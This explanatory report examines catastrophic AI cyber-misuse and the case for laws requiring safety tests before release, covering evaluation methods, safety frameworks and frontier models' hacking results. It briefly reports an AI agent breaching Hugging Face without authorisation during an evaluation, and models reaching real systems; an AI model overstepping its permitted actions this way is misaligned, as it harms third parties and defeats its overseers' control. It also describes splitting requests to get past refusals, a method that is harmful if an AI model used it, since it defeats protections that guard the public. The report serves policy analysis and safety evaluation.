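# Catastrophic AI misuse and the case for safety testing laws before release

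## What is the claim, and what is testing before release?

Testing before release means examining an AI system for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in its safeguards before the developer makes it available to others. Large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already run such tests, mostly voluntarily. Some lawmakers, researchers and company executives want the law to require them. They argue that the most capable systems could soon help people carry out cyberattacks, biological attacks or other acts of mass harm, and that companies should have to check for these dangers before release.

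Whether to require safety testing before release is a practical question for the US Congress in December 2026, with Democrats taking control of both chambers in January. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) lists continuous independent evaluation of the most advanced models among the leading proposals, after a year in which such models made cyberattacks that nobody had authorised. The safety accord that six technology executives signed with President Donald Trump in September is voluntary.

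### The claim in four parts

The case for a testing law rests on four statements, and each of them can be true or false.

1. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can give people serious help with mass harm.
2. They can do so now, or will within a few years.
3. Tests can detect this before release.
4. The law should therefore require the tests.

All four support the argument of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei thinks the danger to computer security has already arrived, citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Biological risks, he writes, "may soon follow". He says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought binding rules were premature, because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so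 it backed laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures. He changed his mind because of the timing of the risks, and he spends far less of the essay on whether tests work.

Opponents of such a law reject different parts of the case for it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accept that the danger is grave but deny that anyone can test for it dependably. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports their worry that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". That is an argument for something stricter than testing. People who want no law at all can raise the same doubt, since companies would have to spend money and time on tests that reveal little. Others may accept both the danger and the tests but see no need for a law because they think companies will test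 anyway. Trump's encouragement of "self-policing", as the Associated Press reports it, fits that last position.

### Frontier models, agents and three ways to do harm

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, such as writing text, producing computer code and answering questions about chemistry, whereas older AI programs did one job. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability when it is built. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write. Few companies can afford that, but other developers follow as the frontier advances. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones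 by six months to a year. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters, and nobody can recall them after release.

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out many steps without a person directing each one. If someone asks a chatbot how to find weak points in a computer network, it will explain the method unless it refuses. An agent can also run the search, read the output, choose the most promising weakness and try to exploit it.

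Harm from such systems can come about in three ways, which people often run together:

- **Misuse:** a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, for instance by having it write the program for an extortion attack.
- **Accident:** the system fails at a job that everyone wanted done, as when an agent misreads an instruction and deletes a hospital's records.
- **Unauthorised action:** an agent takes a harmful step that nobody instructed or permitted.

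In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal evaluation that prompted models to pursue advanced hacking. OpenAI had not asked for an attack on another company.

Misuse and unauthorised action by an AI agent may involve the same hacking skill, but testers need to find out different things about each. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats a model's capability as neutral and locates the risk in the intentions and actions of the person using it. To assess misuse, testers therefore need to know what the model can do and whether its protections would stop someone with bad intentions. To assess unauthorised action, they also need to know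 what an agent does when nobody is asking for harm, which depends on how the developer trained it.

Release is also a less natural checkpoint for unauthorised action by a model than for misuse. The public cannot misuse a model it cannot reach, but a model can act without authorisation before it is released. OpenAI had not released the model involved in the Hugging Face breach, for example. Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), therefore asks for risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, as well as before it sells one.

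### Three kinds of test

A **capability evaluation** measures what a model can do when its testers try to bring out its full ability. In the simplest example, a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a short piece of text on a computer with a security flaw, give the model ordinary hacking tools and see whether it retrieves the text. Bringing out the model's full ability is the hard part. Testers may allow many attempts, use more computing time or test a version that the developer has not trained to refuse, because a determined attacker would look for the same advantages.

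Test scores are easy to compare, but it is also easy to read too much into them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025, it tested the model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed frontier model, and that the best models on the test came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. These results are striking, but they measure how well models answer questions, not how far a beginner using the model would get in a laboratory.

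A **safeguard test** checks whether a model's protections against misuse hold when people try to defeat them. These include training the model to refuse, filtering what goes in and out, and watching accounts for suspicious use. For example, a tester who is refused working malware might then ask for the same program in five harmless-looking pieces. Bengio and colleagues find that users can still sometimes get harmful material by rewording a request or splitting it up, though this has become harder. They also warn against concluding much from a failed attack, because what a red team (a group of testers playing the adversary) finds depends on who is in it, how many rounds it gets and what tools the model can use.

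This test is much less useful for an open-weight model, because a user who has the parameters can turn off the outside filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing. The decision to release then depends mostly on the capability evaluation.

An **uplift trial** compares people who have the model with people who do not on the same task. Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with an AI system than without it, and researchers often express it as a ratio:

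uplift ratio = score with the model ÷ score without it

If beginners with only a web browser complete 20% of a set of tasks, and similar beginners who also have a language model complete 50%, the uplift ratio is 2.5. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one, from 2026, 57 novices worked at computers rather than laboratory benches, and access to models multiplied their accuracy by 4.16. In another, from 2024, 15 teams played attackers, some with the web alone and others with a language model as well. The researchers found no significant difference (p = 0.64, meaning that if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time). The two trials used different models, tasks and kinds of participant, so comparing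 them is not enough to show how fast uplift has grown.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. For example, a model that confidently gives a beginner wrong instructions could set the beginner back. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends reporting scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, along with the statistical uncertainty. The score for the AI alone becomes more important as agents improve, because an agent that can do the whole job does not need a skilled user.

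The result of an uplift trial also depends on what "without the model" means. It usually means with internet access but no AI. Marginal risk is a related idea that uses a wider comparison. It is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, information and released models already allow. If a free model of equal ability were already on the internet, a new model could give a novice a lot of uplift over a web search but add almost no marginal risk.

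### What developers do with the results

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. It is a set of if-then commitments: if tests show that a model has crossed a stated threshold, the company applies stated protections or holds the model back. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies.

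Under OpenAI's policy as of December 2025, for example, a model with "High" biological and chemical capability needs effective safeguards before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the threshold, which a model reaches if it can give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model that reaches "Critical", for instance because it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, needs safeguards during development as well. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability, which Zhang gives as an example of what can happen when a model crosses a high threshold.

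OpenAI measured the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measured it against a world without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, they don't get easier to meet as rival models improve. Several other companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that this could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

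*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies. All of them include protections at release, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody has yet identified. Most also used wording such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The scores are based on documents, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score. Still, it is hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken a framework this loose.

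### The ladder of legal duties

A law can build on this voluntary practice by imposing one or more of the duties in the table, which are listed from least to most demanding for the developer.

| Legal duty | What the developer must do | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | State publicly how it tests and how it responds to results | The developer |
| Test and report | Run tests and tell an authority what they found | The developer |
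| Admit an independent evaluator | Let an outside body test the model or audit the company's safety practices | The developer, with an outsider's findings on record |
| Give a government access | Hand the model to a public agency for a set time before release | The developer, once that time is up |
| Obtain pre-approval | Wait until a public authority agrees | The authority |

California's Senate Bill 53, for example, imposes a duty to publish a policy and follow it. The European Union's AI Act goes further. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, it requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists help with cyberattacks and with weapons of mass harm among these risks.

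"Required testing" can mean any of the three duties in the middle of the table. Amodei's June proposal would make developers submit to testing by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks private testers are inadequate because they lack the capacity and the security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He wants developers to give the National Security Agency access before release. Trump's executive order of June 2026 also provides for up to 30 days of government access, but developers can choose whether to grant it. OpenAI has asked Congress for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. That phrase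 could describe a company's own stopping rule as well as a regulator's.

A power to block also differs from pre-approval, though both can keep a model off the market. Pre-approval bars a developer from releasing a model until the authority approves it, so a slow authority holds up every release. If the authority only has a power to block, the developer may release the model unless the authority stops it, so delay doesn't prevent release. Amodei asks for a power to block, limited to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Gottheimer's bill falls between the two. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

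Support for testing in general is therefore a poor guide to which law a person or company would accept. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's November essay. But according to Common Dreams, he objects that the one federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have let the government block a dangerous model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm.

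## How could an AI system contribute to a catastrophic cyberattack?

A cyberattack on an organisation is a series of tasks, known as an attack chain, and the attacker usually has to complete most of them in order. A widely used version from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven stages, but four broader ones are enough to show what AI changes: reconnaissance, entry, spread and effect. Human attackers face different limits at each stage, so a model that is good at one may make little difference to the whole attack.

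*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind assessment that drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The researchers looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, money or expertise. Complex attacks have mostly come from well-resourced groups because some stages are so demanding. The researchers argue that AI becomes dangerous when it makes those stages quick, inexpensive or easy.

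### What limits attackers at each stage

During reconnaissance, an attacker learns who works at the target, what software it runs and which of its machines face the internet. This is rarely difficult, but it takes hours of reading for each target, so attackers concentrate on victims that are worth the time. A model can do the reading for thousands of organisations. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) warns that attackers could then target niche and custom-built systems that they used to ignore because of the manual effort.

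Attackers gain entry to a system by tricking an employee, logging in with a stolen password or exploiting a software flaw. The first two mostly take labour, whereas finding a new flaw takes skill and time. Rodriguez and colleagues note that discovering a zero-day, a flaw with no fix when attackers first use it, can take months of expert research. AI could shorten that search, but attackers often get in without a new flaw. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

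The first computer an attacker breaks into is seldom the one they want, so they have to spread, which means gaining wider permissions and moving to other computers without setting off an alarm. This takes patience and judgement as well as skill. AI mainly adds speed. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* cites an October 2026 Microsoft report that hackers using AI now need minutes instead of days to steal data, find login details and move deeper into a network. But models are less dependable at this stage. When the security firm Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten frontier models, all of them broke into its test system, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently.

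Finally, the attacker copies data, encrypts files for ransom, wipes disks or sends commands to machinery. At this stage, knowledge of the target matters as much as hacking skill, and a criminal also needs a way to collect payment. Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model can supply much of the technical skill and knowledge, and it saves time. It is less helpful to someone who lacks accomplices or a way to launder a ransom.

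### AI as helper and AI as operator

A model can contribute to these stages as a helper that advises the person running the attack, or as an operator, an agent that runs the attack itself once someone has named a target and an aim. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the risk from helpers "uplift" and the risk from operators "autonomy".

Whether an AI system helps a human attacker or carries out the attack itself affects who can attack and how often. A helper is most useful to someone who can tell good suggestions from bad ones, and each attack still takes up that person's time. When the AI carries out the attack, computing power becomes the main limit, and one person could start hundreds of attacks without understanding any of them. But an AI agent may keep repeating a mistake that a skilled person might have noticed, until a defender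 sees it.

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and thought skilled people would have to stay involved. According to the Israeli news site ynet, Google has since reported that an AI agent, probably run by Russian speakers, found flaws, wrote the code to exploit them and attacked French websites without human help. It is debatable whether that attack was "advanced" in the NCSC's sense.

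### Why small gains in reliability matter

An operator has to get through a long chain without help. Suppose that an attack has *n* steps, that all of them must work, and that each succeeds independently with probability *p*. Then:

chance of completing the attack = *p*ⁿ

Researchers test frontier models on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack about 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.034). At 99% per step, it completes the attack about 72% of the time. A modest improvement on short exercises can therefore take a model from nearly always failing at a long attack to usually succeeding.

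Real attacks depart from this formula, partly because attackers can retry. If an agent gets two independent tries at each step, each with a 90% chance of success, it fails a step only 1% of the time. One retry per step therefore raises the whole attack's chance of success from 3% to 72%.

Attackers can also take a different route when one fails. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the chance of entry as:

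chance of entry = 1 − (1 − chance by phishing) × (1 − chance by software flaw)

With a 30% chance of tricking an employee and a 20% chance of exploiting a flaw, the attacker gets in 44% of the time.

A criminal may not care which organisation they breach, and failed attempts cost so little that a few successes pay for them. An agent with a 3.4% chance of completing an attack against each of 100 organisations would succeed against at least one about 97% of the time, if the attempts were independent. This is why *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that agents don't need to be expert hackers to be effective.

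But failures are often not independent. An agent that has misunderstood a network may make the same mistake on its second try, in which case retrying doesn't help. Each attempt also gives defenders another chance to notice. If they have a 5% chance at each step of detecting and shutting out the intruder, even an attacker who never makes a technical mistake finishes a 32-step attack only 19% of the time (0.95³²), and one who needs retries succeeds less often.

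Current AI agents are poor at avoiding detection. In March 2026 the NCSC observed that their attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). The security firm Horizon3 found that 21 models fell for decoys, such as fake login details, 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Horizon3's chief executive said that good decoys could make AI attackers "completely obsolete", but that a capable attacker might recognise them, according to The Straits Times. Developers could presumably train models to be more suspicious, so this weakness may not last.

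Multiplying estimates for each stage can also produce large errors in practice. Anterola and colleagues did this and got an 8.4% chance of success, yet Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step test network in six of ten attempts. They do not explain the gap. Some of it may arise because their stage estimates are for a ransomware attack on a smaller company, while the test simulates a network takeover.

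### Five routes to mass harm

Most successful intrusions are not disasters. To estimate the harm from a given kind of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities:

expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

AI could increase any of them, most simply by enabling more people to attack, which increases the number of attempts. The NCSC expects skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and sell the resulting tools as a service to novices, hackers for hire and political activists. It thinks this will help novices "from a low base", mostly with opportunistic and disruptive operations. A former head of the agency told Computer Weekly that what worries him most is new actors' growing access to potent cyber capabilities.

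Faster discovery of zero-days matters more for well-defended targets. An organisation that installs every update promptly is safe from most known flaws, but zero-days have no fix yet. A zero-day in widely used software may also expose thousands of organisations to attack, so finding one raises the possible harm as well as the chance of success.

A third route is to exploit flaws that already have a fix. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong, then attack everyone who has not yet installed it. The agent in Google's report worked this way. In 2025 the NCSC said that the time between disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. An organisation that needs weeks to test an update before installing it is therefore exposed for most of those weeks.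 In October 2026, security firms disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites, and the web security company Cloudflare saw hacking attempts surge into the millions. It is not clear whether the attackers used AI.

A single successful attack could do far more damage if the malware spreads by itself, because the attacker does not have to break into each victim separately. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of methods and stops at machines where none of them works. A worm that could use an AI model might try new methods on each machine. This route is more speculative than the others. The most capable models are too large to run on most infected computers, and a worm that relied on a remote model would stop adapting if someone cut the connection.

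The last route is through operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power switches. An attacker who reaches these computers may be able to cut electricity, contaminate water or disable hospital equipment. The NCSC expects faster exploitation of known flaws to raise the threat to critical infrastructure, particularly operational technology with weaker security. It also warns that organisations are connecting AI systems to operational technology, which gives attackers another way in.

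Not all of these routes lead to catastrophe. In their main calculation, Anterola and colleagues let AI increase the number of attacks and their chance of success but keep the harm per success fixed. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A rise of only 0.2% would add $1 billion a year, but that cost might be spread over thousands of frauds and extortions. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Anterola and colleagues describe their figures as illustrative, and their model gives little information about how likely such an incident is.

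### What past attacks cost

Three attacks that predate AI agents show more clearly what it takes to cause a very large loss. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine through a hidden entry point in MeDoc, a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The drug maker Merck had to halt production and borrow vaccines from the US emergency stockpile. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million and ports closed worldwide, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion.

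The May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline was technically much simpler. The pipeline carries 45% of the fuel distributed on the US East Coast, according to JD Supra. CyOTE's *Darkside Ransomware Attack on Colonial Pipeline* (2025) places the ransomware on the company's business network. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, to keep the malware from reaching the systems that ran it. The six-day shutdown caused fuel shortages and emergency declarations in 17 states and Washington, D.C., Axios' *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack's unexpected legacy* (2023) reports.

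A 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States, cost its parent company, UnitedHealth, $3.09 billion that year, including $2.2 billion in direct response costs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*. UnitedHealth also lent $9.03 billion to healthcare providers affected by the attack. The breach exposed the personal information of about 192.7 million people, as PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers' Data* reports.

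These attackers caused enormous losses without having to damage machinery, because many other organisations depended on the victim or, in NotPetya's case, used the same software. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016, and similarly noted that attacks on critical infrastructure firms can do especially large harm to the wider economy. An attacker's choice of victim may therefore matter more than technical skill. An AI agent that can search thousands of companies for weak security might find, by accident, one that many others depend on.

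### Why deaths are rarer than losses

A computer failure usually kills people only indirectly, and staff have time to stop a pipeline safely, work on paper or send ambulances elsewhere. Hospitals have the least room for delay, so they offer the clearest evidence that ransomware can kill. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of hospital ransomware attacks to claims in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Patient volume fell by 17–24% in the first week. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose by 34–38%, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

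That is a large relative increase, but few patients are in an affected hospital during an attack. According to SecureWorld (2024), an earlier version of the research estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The full toll is probably higher because the estimate leaves out patients without Medicare. Even so, the estimated Medicare deaths from six years of attacks on US hospitals are close to the number that Senate Bill 53 sets for a single catastrophe.

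Simply scaling up those figures could underestimate the deaths from a larger attack, because deaths could rise faster than the number of hospitals hit. Sending ambulances elsewhere works only while neighbouring hospitals are open. If AI operators enabled one group to attack every hospital in a region on the same day, patients would have nowhere to go. Long power or water failures could have the same effect.

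There are reasons to doubt that many attackers could or would do this. Operational technology differs from site to site, and an intruder who wants to cause physical damage must understand both the equipment and its safety systems. Someone who can encrypt a water company's email may not know how to poison its water. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, was built for a specific type of industrial equipment. A model with engineering knowledge could help an attacker understand the equipment, but manuals and public documents may not describe how a particular plant is wired. Attackers also get few chances to practise unnoticed.

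Criminals make up a large share of attackers, and most of them want money. A ransomware gang gains little from killing patients, and it has much to lose if a government starts treating it as a security threat. An increase in such attackers would therefore lead to more extortion before it led to more sabotage.

This limits deliberate mass killing better than it limits accidental disruption. The Colonial and Change Healthcare attackers wanted ransoms, but both attacks disrupted essential services across a large part of the United States. Some attackers do want destruction. The White House and the British government blamed the NotPetya attack on the Russian military. About 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to the security company ESET, but the attack also hit companies around the world.

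### The balance between attack and defence

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone attacks. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But the system left 39% of the flaws unpatched, and an attacker may need only one of them.

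Finding more flaws creates work for everyone who runs the software. ThaiCERT's *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned of a "patch wave", a surge of security updates as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. Each update protects the organisations that install it, but attackers can also study it to find the flaw in systems that have not been updated.

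Dave Chismon, another senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks defenders cannot automate as freely as attackers. An attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit either works or does not, whereas a defender may never know whether a change prevented an attack. If an attack fails, the attacker can usually try again, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon argues that someone therefore has to check each defensive action, while attackers can let their agents run.

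Results from live contests are less one-sided. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports competitions in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems under the same constraints. When a defence counted only if the defenders kept their services running, the difference between the rates of successful defence and successful entry was not statistically significant. The study calls this near-parity, but there may have been too few contests to detect a real difference. Both sides also had a capable agent from the start, whereas in 2025 the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It expected a divide between systems that keep up and a large number that do not.

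Early polling suggests that experts increasingly expect AI to favour attackers in the short term, according to Zhang. Past experience is somewhat reassuring about the longer term. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, recalls similar fears when easy-to-use hacking tools such as Metasploit spread in the 2000s. Those tools did not make hacking effortless, and serious defenders began using them to test their own systems. On this view, the danger is greatest before defenders adapt. However, the comparison is limited because someone still had to operate Metasploit, whereas an AI agent can operate such tools itself.

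Evidence from 2026 is inconclusive. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks, Martin reports. Google's figures look more worrying. The number of flaws being exploited nearly doubled between January and August, and attackers used 22 zero-days in August alone, according to ynet. Both accounts can be right, because attackers can exploit twice as many flaws without breaking into twice as many organisations. In November the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that AI was extending the reach of cyberattacks while giving defenders new ways to detect them, as EconoTimes' *GAO Says AI Expands Cyberattack Reach While Aiding U.S. Defenders* (2026) reports. A software company with its own security researchers is well placed to use those tools, but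 a small water utility that struggles to install ordinary updates will probably suffer from the wider attacks first.

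## What have tests shown that frontier models can do in cyber operations?

Researchers test hacking ability with isolated puzzles, with real software that may contain unknown flaws, and with simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. By autumn 2026, the best models solved nearly all the puzzles, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and could sometimes complete an attack on a simulated company network without help. There is much less evidence about how they perform when security staff try to stop them.

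### Isolated puzzles

Puzzles are the easiest tests to run and score. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, has a set of 96. It grades them by the experience a person would need to solve them, from a technical background with little knowledge of security to more than ten years in the field. A model might have to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, break into a website or defeat weak encryption. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

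This kind of test has become too easy for the best models. In UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once UK AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process. UK AISI uses these tasks to estimate that cyber ability doubles in a matter of months, but a test that models almost always pass cannot measure how far ahead the best one is.

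A high score on puzzles is also weak evidence that a model can carry out a whole attack. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that write code or analyse a network well, then fail when they have to put such tasks in order or fix their own errors. Puzzles also give a model a large hint, because it can assume that somebody put a flaw there for it to find.

### Flaws in real software

An attacker searching real software doesn't get that hint, and after finding a flaw also has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. Many flaws only crash a program, so finding one does not guarantee that an attacker can break in.

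When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said that over a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of them without human steering. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic also reported that the model had combined four flaws into a browser exploit that escaped two sandboxes, the barriers that keep a web page's code away from the rest of the computer.

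Anthropic published technical details only for some of the flaws that developers had already fixed. That was sensible, since details of the rest would have helped attackers, but it meant outsiders could not check the total at the time. The OpenBSD bug is good evidence in that the model could not have copied the answer from its training data if nobody had reported the bug in 27 years.

Mythos Preview improved on earlier models most in writing exploits. Anthropic gave it and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the same set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most worried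 in its internal tests by the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those exploits into complete attacks.

Other tests show a smaller gap. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on CyberGym, which uses known flaws in real software. The Firefox figures show how abruptly a model can become useful for a particular task, but they come from one component of one program and do not mean that Mythos Preview is 90 times better at hacking. Anthropic ran these tests itself.

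### Could cheaper models find the same flaws?

The best-known objection to Anthropic's claims came from AISLE, a security company with a competing AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that AISLE gave small, inexpensive open-weight models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and that the models "recovered much of the same analysis". All eight models detected a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. One of the eight cost only $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), according to the passage quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. Another small model worked out the core of the OpenBSD bug. Fort concludes that a company's advantage comes from the system built around a model, including the security expertise that goes into that system, rather than from the model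 itself.

AISLE used the same flaws and code as Anthropic, and its result shows that small models can understand these flaws. But Mythos Preview had to find them in large bodies of code, while AISLE gave its models the right extract. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that AISLE's models also received a description of the flaw to look for and hints about its type. Recognizing a flaw with this help is much easier than finding it in the first place.

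AISLE accepted that its first test involved this kind of help and ran another. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that fed the entire kernels, or cores, of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD operating systems to inexpensive models piece by piece. The program found real bugs without anyone pointing it to the right extract. This is a much better answer to Anthropic because it tests searching for bugs as well as recognising them. AISLE also points to public security advisories for one FreeBSD release cycle, which credit it and Anthropic with three flaws each. That count leaves out flaws that either company had found but not yet made public.

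The evidence therefore supports the sceptics on finding flaws, where low prices let a user run a weaker model many times. XBOW, a company that makes AI tools for security testing, has seen the same pattern in its own tests. One of its researchers told CyberScoop that cheaper models given more time can now "leapfrog the big frontier model", whereas six months earlier an open-source model would have got lost on a long task. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise argues that the ability to find flaws has risen steadily since 2024 and did not suddenly appear with Mythos.

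None of this removes the gap in writing exploits that Anthropic measured on Firefox. It also isn't clearly reassuring, because if inexpensive models that anyone can download can find serious flaws, Mythos is less exceptional but more people can already do some of what made it alarming.

### A complete attack on a simulated network

UK AISI's main test of complete attacks is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers in four sections. An attack on it has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The agent begins with access to the network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the agent must then explore, steal login details, move from computer to computer and copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. The agent works with Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools, and can use up to 100 million tokens.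 UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

| Model | UK AISI report | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and the early version of Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos was the first model to finish the whole attack. Performance was still improving when the models reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker willing to spend more would probably do better. A run of that length cost about $85 at Opus 4.6 prices.

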